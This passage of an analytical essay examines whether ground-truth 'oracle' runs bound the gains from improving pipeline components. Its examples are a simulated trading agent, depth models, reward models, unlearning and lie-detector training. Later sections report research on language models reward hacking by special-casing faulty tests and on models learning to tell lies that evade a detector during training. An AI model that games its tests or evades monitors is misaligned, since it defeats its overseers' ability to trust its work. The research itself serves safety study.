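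The interaction distinguishes the three rows, but it is a net figure, so positive interactions on some cases can cancel negative ones on others. In the processor, for example, the same two kinds of delay overlap at some points in a program and follow each other at other points. Analysis of variance, the usual statistical method for factorial experiments, also loses the sign because it squares the effects, which is one reason Fields and colleagues rejected it.

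A factorial design also tests only two versions of each component, so it can't show whether most of the gain would come with the first small improvement or only when the component is nearly perfect. Finding out requires testing degraded oracles as well, which multiplies the number of runs again.

### A market detector with nothing to add

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* audits a financial agent and shows what can remain unknown when a combination is missing. Ali Alzahrani built both the agent and a simulated market with ten assets. The market switches between boom, stagnation and crisis. Crises take up about 5% of days and last about 45 trading days on average. The simulator records the true state, or regime, so ground truth is available without extra work.

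The agent makes 69 monthly decisions in each run, in five steps:

1. A detector estimates the regime from past returns.
2. A controller chooses settings, such as how much risk to accept.
3. A generator, which is a trained model, produces 512 scenarios for the next period's returns.
4. A check accepts the scenarios or asks for new ones.
5. An optimiser uses the scenarios to choose a portfolio, with limits on the share of each asset and on how much it can trade.

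The end metric is the Sharpe ratio, as before.

Alzahrani first measured how much perfect knowledge of the regime could help, using simple policies in place of the agent. One policy was given the regime but could only switch between two portfolios, one with equal amounts of every asset and one with the lowest variance. It scored 0.07 more than the best fixed blend of the two, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.15. A policy given the same information and a separate portfolio for each regime scored 0.28 more than the fixed blend, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.36. In the notation J*(I, A), I stayed the same between the two policies and A grew. An experimenter who had tried only the two-portfolio policy might have concluded that knowing the regime hardly helped.

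The 0.28 reflects more than the value of knowing the regime, however. The comparison policy could only blend two portfolios, so it had less freedom as well as less information. A fixed portfolio chosen from the full range might have done better than the blend, in which case knowing the regime would have added less.

Feeding the true regime to the generator changed the agent's score by only 0.04 over 16 paired runs, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.19, even though the agent's detector was poor and a better one seemed likely to help a lot. The share of crises that the detector recognised fell from 54% to 7% as extreme returns became more common in the simulation.

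The cause was the generator, which reproduced only 29% of the true difference between boom and crisis. Alzahrani also tested the optimiser by replacing boom scenarios with crisis scenarios. The optimiser's portfolio moved in roughly the right direction, and slightly further than the reference policy did, so it would have used accurate forecasts if the generator had supplied them.

This is an example of masking, in which improving one component doesn't raise the score because a downstream component doesn't make use of the better input. The audit therefore treats a higher score after a component is replaced as showing that value was being lost there, but treats an unchanged score as inconclusive. The component may be useless, or something downstream may be masking its value. For this reason, Alzahrani records the claim that a better detector would not help as "unresolved", a verdict distinct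 from "supported", "unsupported" and "not evaluated".

The experiment supports the claim that perfect detection would add no more than about 0.19 to this agent with its present generator, but it does not bound the gain for agents with a better generator. Even the 0.19 bound is loose, since it is two thirds of the 0.28 that the regime-based portfolios gained.

Several other changes did not raise the score. Using 4,096 scenarios instead of 512 lowered it by 0.03, and removing the limit on trading lowered it by 0.09. The only large gain, 0.68, came from bypassing the generator and giving the optimiser clean historical returns from the true regime. But Alzahrani also supplied the true regime in the comparison run, so this is the gain from perfecting the generator when detection is already perfect. The table combines the results, with x marking the combination the audit did not include. The bottom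 right figure is rough because its two parts come from different sets of runs.

| | Present generator | Clean historical returns |
|---|---|---|
| Present detector | 0 | x |
| True regime | +0.04 | about +0.72 |

Once the generator is fixed, the detector's headroom is about 0.72 − x, where x is the gain from clean returns with the present detector. If x is 0.68, perfect detection would add only 0.04. If clean returns are useless when the detector misses most crises, x is close to zero and perfect detection would add about 0.72. The missing combination also affects what the positive result means, because the generator's headroom could be much less than 0.68 for anyone who has to use the present detector.

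A floor run can mislead in the same way as an oracle run. When Alzahrani bypassed the check on the scenarios, the average score went from 0.56 to 0.55, and the largest loss from a peak fell from 10.5% to 9.9%. In a separate comparison, the agent scored 0.41 without the check. With five runs each and a standard deviation of about 0.3, neither result is strong evidence about the check's value. A safeguard may also appear worthless because the test has no case that requires it.

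### Repairing the generator piece by piece

Alzahrani traced part of the generator's failure to too few sampling steps and too few crises in its training data. Correcting both raised the share of the boom–crisis difference that the generator reproduced from 47% to 186%. (The 47% differs from the earlier 29% because this version was trained separately.) The score rose by only 0.075, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.25. The repaired generator got the direction of the difference nearly right but made it about twice its true size, so its total error in average returns increased.

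The generator's output reaches the optimiser in three forms: average returns, covariances (how assets move together) and the scenarios themselves, which contain the rare extreme losses. In the last experiment, a full factorial, Alzahrani replaced these forms with values from clean historical returns in all eight combinations, with six paired runs of each.

| Replaced with clean history | Change in Sharpe ratio | 95% interval |
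|---|---|---|
| Covariances | −0.001 | ±0.001 |
| Averages | +0.020 | ±0.206 |
| Scenarios | +0.079 | ±0.066 |
| Averages and covariances | +0.020 | ±0.212 |
| Scenarios and covariances | +0.079 | ±0.066 |
| Averages and scenarios | +0.221 | ±0.160 |
| All three | +0.218 | ±0.164 |

Correcting the covariances makes no difference in any combination. Correcting the averages gains 0.020 alone, but 0.142 once the scenarios are correct. The Shapley value of the averages is 0.080, about halfway between the two. Going by these estimates, an upper bound on the value of better averages would have to be at least 0.142, seven times the gain from correcting them alone.

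The interaction between averages and scenarios is 0.221 − 0.020 − 0.079 = +0.122, more than half of the total gain. But the interval for a nearly identical index runs from about −0.06 to 0.30, so the experiment can't rule out that the gains add up or even overlap. Alzahrani therefore records this interaction as unresolved too. Repairing averages and scenarios together did improve on the baseline, and the audit counts that claim as supported. But it did not record how much risk each combination took, so some of the improvement may come from a riskier portfolio.

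The factorial experiment doesn't explain the gain of 0.68 from bypassing the generator either. Correcting all three forms gained only 0.218, but the two experiments used separately trained generators, different numbers of runs and different baselines (0.635 and 0.465). It is unclear from these results whether the three forms account for everything the generator loses.

More runs would have narrowed the interval. If the true interaction is 0.12, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 30 paired runs, and Alzahrani estimates that 20 to 30 would settle the question. Alzahrani kept only summaries, not the results of each run, and so could not calculate an interval for the 0.142. The main set of experiments takes about 25 minutes on a single processor core, and Alzahrani acknowledges that computing time was never the obstacle.

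## Can better inputs fail to help, or do harm?

In the financial agent, the true market state made little difference because the next component made poor use of it. A better input can also make a pipeline worse. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe self-defeating improvements, in which a new version of one model does better on its own test but a second model that relies on its output does worse, even after developers retrain the second model to suit the first.

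Wu and colleagues were considering large industrial systems in which thousands of models may feed one another. Separate teams or outside suppliers often train these models on different schedules, so nobody can train the whole system together.

### Three sources of error

Suppose an upstream model passes its output to a downstream model. Let L be the downstream model's average loss, and compare it with three lower figures. L* is the lowest loss that any downstream model could achieve with ideal inputs. L_v is the lowest that is possible with the upstream model's actual output. L_H is the lowest that the developers' chosen kind of downstream model, such as a linear classifier, can achieve with that output. Then

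L − L* = (L_v − L*) + (L_H − L_v) + (L − L_H).

Wu and colleagues call the three bracketed terms upstream error, downstream approximation error and downstream estimation error. If the downstream model gets worse after an upstream improvement, at least one of these errors must have grown.

Upstream error grows when the new output lacks information that the downstream task needs. Suppose an upstream model describes animals in photographs, and its developers make it better at telling cats from dogs. If the new version describes all dogs alike, a downstream model that identifies breeds will get worse. Ground-truth labels of "cat" or "dog" would have the same fault, because they omit useful information that a real component could convey.

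Approximation error grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the better input. Suppose one component outputs the change each transaction makes to an account's balance, and the next component flags every value above a single threshold. A third of the transactions are thefts (−10), a third are secret payments into the account (+10) and a third are harmless (0). If the first component is faulty and drops minus signs, it outputs 10, 10 and 0, so a threshold of 5 flags both kinds of harmful transaction and no harmless ones. With the true values, even the best threshold misclassifies a third of the transactions. The oracle run does worse than the baseline even after re-tuning, so it doesn't give an upper bound.

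Estimation error grows when the downstream model could use the better input but has too few examples to learn how. Suppose the old component sorts actions into two groups, one harmful and one harmless. Six labelled examples are probably enough to learn which is which. If a better component instead reports which of 100 types each action belongs to, six examples cover at most six types, and the downstream model has to guess about the rest. More training data would fix this, but it would not help the single threshold.

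In a pipeline with two upstream models, improving one can also make the pair worse. Suppose one monitor catches the first 80 of 100 harmful actions and another catches the last 60, so that together they catch all 100. Developers then improve the second monitor until it catches 80, but these are the same 80 that the first one catches, so the pair now misses 20. Wu and colleagues call this kind of loss upstream compatibility error. A perfect second monitor would still bring the total to 100.

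### A better depth model and worse detection

Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from a vehicle. Two side-by-side cameras photograph the road. A depth model estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the two images. A fixed program converts the disparities into a three-dimensional map, and separate models detect cars and pedestrians in it.

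The researchers trained the old version of the depth model to minimise errors in depth and the new version to minimise errors in disparity. The new version had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 against 1.28. The table shows the average precision of two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of depth | Cars, Point-RCNN | Cars, Frustum PointNet | Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet |
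|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 39.91 | 33.64 | 34.42 | 43.02 |
| New model | 38.75 | 32.78 | 27.64 | 43.10 |
| Ground truth | 68.06 | 55.46 | 55.19 | 62.16 |

Neither depth model came close to the result with ground truth, which remained the upper bound in all four cases. But in three of them, the system scored lower with the better depth model than with the worse one. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error, so the small losses on cars could be chance. The loss of almost seven points on pedestrians is harder to explain that way.

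The researchers attribute the loss on cars to upstream error. Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so a small error in disparity causes an error in depth that grows with the square of the distance, and is four times as large at 40 metres as at 20. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond, and most of the cars were relatively far away.

This explanation doesn't work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new model was better. However, the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, and this probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the new depth model raised the scores of Point-RCNN from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet from 44.10 to 46.14.

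Removing them turned the loss into a gain, but it also lowered the old depth model's Point-RCNN score from 34.42 to 30.53. A developer who could choose the better training set for each depth model would compare 34.42 with 34.20 and find no gain from the new depth model. With Frustum PointNet, the developer would compare 44.10 with 46.14 and find a gain of about two points.

Car detection had 28 points of headroom, but a funder could not assume that halving the depth model's error would bring half of it. The harm here came from moving errors from near objects to distant ones, which degraded oracles may not reveal. If an experimenter added the same amount of random error at every distance, car detection might decline smoothly as the error grew.

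### When the true reward is a poor teacher

When ground truth serves as a training reward, the part downstream is the learning process itself, which may make poor use of the truth.

Companies often train language models with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a language model can still learn extremely slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model.

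Suppose a language model nearly always gives one of three answers, A, B or C, in rising order of quality. A reward model scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, and uses the rest of its scale for answers that the language model almost never writes. This ranking is perfect, but training reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the average, and these rewards differ by at most 0.002, so the language model hardly changes. Another reward model that scored them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 would rank B and C in the wrong order, but training with it would quickly stop the language model from giving A.

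Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the variance V of the reward over the answers that the language model is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3). If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result also covers the time needed to raise the true quality of the answers. (Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so comparisons between reward models make sense only on a common scale.)

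In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. Human judgements are expensive, so they used an existing high-quality reward model as ground truth. They trained five other reward models to imitate it, all of them less accurate. They also made a compressed version of the ground truth by pushing its rewards closer together without changing their order. The table gives figures for the ground truth, its compressed version, and the imitations with the most and least variance.

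| Reward | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with most variance | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Imitation with least variance | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Ground truth | 100% | 0.256 |
| Compressed ground truth | 100% | 0.111 |

The compressed ground truth raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the imitations raised true quality faster than even the ordinary ground truth. This advantage faded with longer training. True quality levelled off sooner under the imitations than under ground truth, and could fall as the language model learned to exploit their errors.

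An oracle run stopped after one pass would therefore have set a "ceiling" that a real reward model could beat. After one pass, a reward's variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Its accuracy had a correlation of −0.40, partly because the comparison included the compressed ground truth. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

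Ground-truth rewards give a reliable upper bound when the reward is used only to select answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal when a system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. This selection depends only on the order of the rewards, whereas training also depends on their spread.

Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models and found that the best reward model depended on the language model being trained. One reward model's scores had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it increased those scores the most, but it was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise accordingly. An oracle run with one language model may therefore be a poor guide to how another would learn from the same rewards.

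### Rewards for agents with limits

The idea of deliberately training an agent on something other than the true goal is older. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took it from evolution, which favours reproductive success but gives animals pleasure in food, play and exploration. They distinguish a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward function that the agent learns from. The optimal reward function, which need not be the fitness function, is the one that produces the highest average fitness for a given agent over a range of environments.

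In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating adds to fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many did better than the best reward function based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The best penalty for being thirsty while hungry was 0.04, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1. If the reward for drinking was too high, the agent spent too little time eating.

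Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that such rewards help because they make up for the agent's limits. In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches one, and it doesn't remember where it has already looked. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

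| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Limited agent, rewarded for each worm | 0.0000086 |
| Agent that moves at random | 0.0060 |
| Limited agent with the best alternative reward | 0.0745 |
| Agent that tracks where it has looked | 0.1153 |

With the true reward, the limited agent did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. The best alternative reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking an action the agent had not recently taken in the same place. With this reward, the limited agent ate 65% as many worms as the agent that kept track.

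The experiment violates two of the conditions for a valid bound. The agent can't make the best use of the true reward, and the alternative reward contains information that the true reward doesn't. The alternative reward depends on the agent's history, so it partly makes up for the agent's missing memory.

The alternative rewards lose their advantage as the agent's limits disappear. In another version, the agent could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. At intermediate depths, the best alternative reward sometimes helped as much as planning two more steps ahead. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, the true reward was optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits never needs a reward other than the designer's own. If they are right, an oracle reward becomes a better guide to the ceiling as learning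 algorithms improve.

### "Even ground truth was not enough"

Researchers use ground truth to estimate a maximum gain, and also to show that improving one component would not solve a problem. Suppose a developer wants to stop at least 90 of the 100 harmful actions in the monitor example. Even a perfect monitor stops only 80 with the current reviewer, so improving the monitor alone would not meet that target.

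A single result of this kind refutes the claim that a perfect monitor is always sufficient. A perfect monitor could still be sufficient with a different reviewer, since one re-tuned to suit it might stop 95 actions. The result also doesn't make the monitor a poor target for research. With the present monitor, even a perfect reviewer would stop only 60 actions, so the developer can't reach 90 without a better monitor.

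The further conclusion that nothing else in the monitor's place would be enough holds only if ground truth is the best possible input. That conclusion would have been wrong for Sorg and colleagues' bird. A different reward brought the agent almost two thirds of the way to the performance of the agent with a memory, though someone who saw it fail with the true reward might have decided that no reward could help it and only a better memory would.

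### Perfect labels and more hacking

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and Gillioz (2025) show that a model can learn to hack from examples that contain no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with some tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a problem might ask for the smallest of three numbers, with a test that expects 20 when the numbers are 10, 20 and 0. To pass every test, the model has to write a special case for the wrong one, which counts as a hack.

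The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it hacked in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers to each problem, kept one that was not a hack, and filtered the results again with a language-model judge. They also checked many of the answers by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.

They then trained the model on these examples with the instruction removed from the prompts, and it hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in place during training, hacking fell. The labels were equally good in both cases, so label quality can't explain the difference.

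A plausible explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. Of the 146 examples, half mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one case, the model considered a workaround for the incorrect tests and then wrote the correct function. Thinking about the tests was a natural response to the original instruction, but with that instruction removed, the examples taught the model to do so without being asked.

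Training other OpenAI models on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both of which had hacked often before training. The honest final answers seem to discourage hacking and the reasoning seems to encourage it, so the net effect may depend on how much the model hacked to begin with. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

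The comparison across models also tested whether subliminal learning could explain the effect. In subliminal learning, a model's writing can pass its tendencies to a copy of the same model through patterns unrelated to the text's meaning. This usually doesn't work between different models. Removing the instruction made a difference in all the models compared, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

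Better labels still reduced hacking in this experiment compared with training only on hacks, which produced the most hacking of all when the instruction was again removed. But even with accurate labels, hacking remained above its starting level.

The result shows that correct labels on final answers don't prevent hacking under every training method. Such labels may still be enough in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Steering RL Training*, for example, penalties based on ground truth reduced hacking to about 0%. Azarbal and Gillioz think that changing the prompt in this way is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They found the effect only in this coding task and in a multiple-choice version of it.

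### Were the labels perfect?

The labels were probably close to perfect as judgments of the final code. The multiple-choice version supports this, because the model chose between two given programs and nobody needed a judge to recognise the hack. But the labels were not perfect as judgments of the whole answer, including the reasoning. A label that took reasoning into account might have rejected many of the examples in which the model planned to pass the tests.

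Alex Turner, who supervised the project, sees the result as evidence that training reinforces the reasoning behind a rewarded answer as well as the answer itself. If he is right, the labels were ground truth about outcomes when the reasoning needed labeling too. The experiment then provides little evidence about how much could be gained from better labels, because labels of reasoning might still work.

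Other readers questioned how surprising the result was. Azarbal and Gillioz stress that the training and test problems were of exactly the same kind, so the model didn't have to generalise to a new task. But one commenter pointed out that the researchers removed hacks from the training answers but not from the test answers, so the two still differed. Another suggested that the filtering had favoured problems that are hard to hack. On those problems, thinking about a hack without carrying it out may be as close to hacking as the model can get. Choosing the best of ten answers keeps most problems in the set, which reduces this bias but may not eliminate it.

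Training on the examples without their reasoning would help settle the matter, and so would removing the examples that mention tests. In the discussion, Azarbal predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models.

The same team later reversed the method in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz et al., 2025). They had models write answers under prompts that discouraged bad behaviour, then trained the models on those answers under more permissive prompts. This reduced several kinds of cheating even though cheating still earned more reward. The developers could therefore improve the result without improving the labels.

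Changing the prompts was less useful when the labels were good. In one experiment, the reward depended on a lie detector. When the detector caught 70% of lies, training with changed prompts gave better results than ordinary training. When it caught 95%, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while training with changed prompts reduced it only to 6.0%. The 1.6-point gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. But the pattern suggests that better labels and better prompts partly fix the same problem, which would make their interaction negative.

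### The same outputs from different weights

An experiment on unlearning separates the effect of a perfect target from the effect of the training method. Unlearning aims to remove a capability from a trained model, such as knowledge that helps people build weapons. Existing methods usually suppress the capability without erasing it, and a little further training brings it back.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a perfect target would solve this. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then tried to remove its Korean. They also trained an identical model on English alone. They call this model the oracle because its outputs show exactly how a model that had never seen Korean would behave.

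Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the difference between the two models' outputs was close to zero. They trained a second student from random weights to match the same outputs. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, using several learning rates and recording the fastest recovery.

The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where the goal was to remove multiplication and division from a model but keep addition and subtraction.

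Both students matched the same perfect target almost exactly, so the difference must come from their starting weights. For these models, output matching is not enough to remove a capability when training starts from weights that already contain it. The same target worked with a fresh student, so a developer who had tested only the bilingual student might have wrongly concluded that an ideal target was useless.

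Even an imperfect target can be enough if the training method is better. Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted capability with existing unlearning methods, then trained a fresh student to imitate the suppressed model. In some cases, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The quality of the target still mattered. In the arithmetic experiment, the best unlearning method left the model with 80% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 1.3% on those it was supposed to lose. Another method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the student trained to imitate that model resisted relearning less well.

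Training a fresh student takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights. They shrank the weights, added random noise and trained the model to restore its behaviour from before the damage. More damage made the capability harder to relearn but required more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute.

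The gains were less clear on a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. The knowledge became harder to relearn, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained the damaged model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as was used in its original training.

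## Does the bound hold when the model adapts to its monitor?

When a developer uses a detector in training, lies that escape it become more common if they receive more reward than honest answers. The detector then misses most of the trained model's lies, so its true positive rate can be far lower than the developer measured before training. An oracle run can't reproduce this failure, because ground truth identifies every lie and leaves none for training to reinforce. The result may still be a valid upper bound, but one that no real detector can come close to.

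### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied the quality of a lie detector and measured how honest the trained models were. They built a set of 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, a finance chief asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened with the company's app. The background information says that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer admits this and the deceptive one denies it.

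The researchers trained a probe on about 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They simulated a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer a lie to the truth if they don't recognise the lie, and expert reviewers, who prefer the truth but see only the answers the probe flags. They scored an unflagged lie 2, a truthful answer 1 and a flagged lie −1. After they added some randomness, the labels favoured an unflagged lie over the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie over the truth 12% of the time.

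Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, in two ways. One was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method from the LeetCode experiments, which reinforces a model's above-average answers, as scored here by a reward model. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model writes nothing during training and learns to favour the preferred answer in each existing pair.

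| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across the GRPO runs, lying exceeded 85% once the true positive rate fell below about 75%. With DPO, it rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates. The original model lied in about 22% of its answers, so GRPO with the 95% detector made it more honest than before. (GPT-4o decided which answers were lies, and agreed with people on 91% of a sample, so the smaller figures are approximate.)

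### Why the last few points can matter most

In the monitor and reviewer example, each ten-point increase in true positive rate stopped eight more harmful actions, however good the monitor already was. The GRPO results look more like a step. Raising the true positive rate from 0 to 57% can have reduced lying by at most 7 percentage points, since a model can't lie more than 100% of the time, while raising it from 57% to 95% reduced lying by 85 points.

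The rewards help to explain the step. If the detector flags a share u of the lies that the model tells during training, a lie earns

2(1 − u) − u = 2 − 3u

on average, compared with 1 for the truth. Lying therefore pays only if u is below one third. If the 57% detector had caught 57% of the model's lies throughout training, a lie would have earned 0.29, and honesty would have paid better. But almost all of the trained model's lies escaped that detector.

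At the other extreme, a model that always knew which lies would escape detection would earn a reward of 2 for each one, however few there were, so it would keep lying unless the detector was perfect. An oracle run would then show very large headroom that no real detector could capture any of. The models that Cundy and Gleave trained fell between these extremes. A learner that was better at finding the detector's mistakes would push the threshold closer to 100%.

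Part of the reason is probably that a better detector leaves fewer mistakes to learn from. Among 60,000 deceptive answers, a detector that catches 57% leaves 25,800 unflagged, one that catches 95% leaves 3,000, and one that catches 99% leaves 600. Going from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of the remaining examples, while the same four-point gain from 50% removes only 8%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this explains everything. In one set of runs, as the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of unflagged lies that the reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%, but lying rose from about 25% to 90%.

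A straight line between the baseline and oracle results is therefore a poor guide to the value of partial progress. With a threshold at 75%, improving a detector from 50% to 70% might achieve almost nothing, while improving it from 70% to 80% might achieve most of the gain seen with the oracle. In that case, a funder who judged the programme by its first improvement would stop too early.

An oracle degraded with random errors can put the step in the wrong place. The model can't learn to exploit random errors, so u stays equal to the true positive rate, and honesty should earn more reward than lying once that rate exceeds one third. Cundy and Gleave's comparison with random spot checks illustrates this. They calculate that labelling 120,000 answers with an 80% detector takes 54,600 expert labels. If experts checked that many answers at random instead, they would catch about 45% of lies, and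 a lie would earn an average reward of about 0.64. Random checks would therefore favour honesty even though they catch a smaller share of lies than the 57% detector. Cundy and Gleave did not train a model this way, so the prediction is untested.

With a real detector, the last few points of true positive rate also bring many more false alarms, whereas ground truth provides them with none. Cundy and Gleave could raise the rate by lowering the score at which the probe flags an answer, but the probe then flagged more honest answers too. On 60,000 truthful answers, a true positive rate of about 68% meant roughly 60 false alarms, 91% meant 600, and anything above 99% meant more than 6,000.

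The detector's false positive rate depends heavily on its training data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to larger models. At a true positive rate of 90%, a detector trained on the same kind of examples flagged 0.3% of honest answers with a Llama model and 1.9% with a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% with Llama and 43% to 67% with Qwen.

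The threshold also depends on other settings in the pipeline. GRPO training included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which was mostly honest. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and a stronger one reduced lying towards zero. With a 91% detector, the penalty made much less difference. A developer with the poorer detector could thus get much of the apparent headroom from a better detector by strengthening the penalty instead. But a strong penalty also limits what else the model can learn, and Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether leading developers could accept that limit.

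### A better reward model and more lies

Cundy and Gleave also improved the reward model. In the main GRPO runs, it learned from labels that showed only the answer the simulated reviewers preferred in each pair. In another set of runs, the researchers trained it on the underlying values of 2, 1 and −1. This is close to an oracle substitution, although the reward model still had to predict the values for new answers.

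Models generally lied more at a given detector quality when trained with the better reward model. The researchers report that models became mostly honest above a true positive rate of about 75% with the better reward model, compared with about 60% with the ordinary one. Elsewhere they put the ordinary threshold at 70% to 75%, so the size of the shift is uncertain. A developer whose detector was near the threshold could have made the model less honest by improving the reward model.

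The rewards were "true" only in that they matched the labelling rules, which gave an unflagged lie a higher reward than the truth, so a more accurate reward model reproduced that flaw more closely. With a perfect detector there would be no unflagged lies, and the harm should disappear. An experimenter who replaced only the reward model might find negative headroom and conclude that better reward models are undesirable, when the fault was in the detector.

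Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar pattern in 11 models with 600 million to 405 billion parameters. They measured how often each reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest answer. The more often it did this, the more undetected lies the trained model told, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.94.

When detectors caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies. But larger models tended to tell fewer undetected lies after training, which the researchers attribute partly to their being more honest before reinforcement learning. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest. Replacing the detector with ground truth might not have reduced either figure to zero, because the penalty kept each model close to its original behavior, which already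 included lying.

### When more information leaves a player worse off

Perfect information can also harm the person who receives it. Under Blackwell's theorem, the truth is never worse than another signal, but the theorem assumes that nobody else responds to what the decision-maker knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) explains how the result can fail when others do respond, using the example of two manufacturers of the same good.

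Suppose the price is 12 minus the total number of units made, and production costs nothing. If the manufacturers choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units. The price is 4, and each earns 16.

If the second manufacturer can see the first one's output before choosing its own, the first can make 6 units, knowing that the second will then do best by making 3. The price falls to 3, so the first earns 18. The second earns 9, which is 7 less than it earned without perfect information.

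The second manufacturer would like to promise to ignore the information and make 4 units. But once the first has made 6, keeping that promise would bring in 8 instead of 9. The first manufacturer knows this, so it has no reason to believe the promise.

An oracle run on recorded cases would miss the loss. The records would show the first manufacturer making 4 units. A second manufacturer who learned this would still make 4, so the measured headroom would be zero, while the real effect of the information is −7. The upper bound also fails in this example, because the second manufacturer earns more with no information than with ground truth.

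Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game, a small increase in information can leave a player worse off, unless the ways the game may change are restricted. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) studies players who can pay for a chance to learn an opponent's move. In one game, making this information cheaper lowers the buyer's payoff because the opponent chooses a safe option more often.

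The lie-detector experiments don't show that ground truth causes this kind of harm. The closest result comes from a variant in which Cundy and Gleave rejected flagged answers without sending them to an expert. One model trained this way with a detector at 95% sensitivity lied much more than models trained with slightly less sensitive detectors. Cundy and Gleave suspect that false alarms were the cause, and ground truth would not produce any. Hollinsworth and colleagues later found that this variant performed about as well as the original method.

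### Other experiments with probes in training

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable case, in which probes were used to reduce false claims in long answers by Google's Gemma-3-12B. One group of probes identified doubtful claims, which the model then retracted or corrected. Another group scored these repairs and supplied the training reward. The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Even with the untrained model, the monitoring system reduced false claims by about 31%.

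The probes that supplied the reward ranked repairs about as well after training as before. During training, they read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which training couldn't alter. Prasad and colleagues warn that longer training might still weaken the probes. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, and the researchers estimate that using their ground-truth source, a larger model with web search, would have cost $344,064. They didn't train a model on ground-truth rewards, so it is unknown how much better those rewards would have worked than the probes' rewards.

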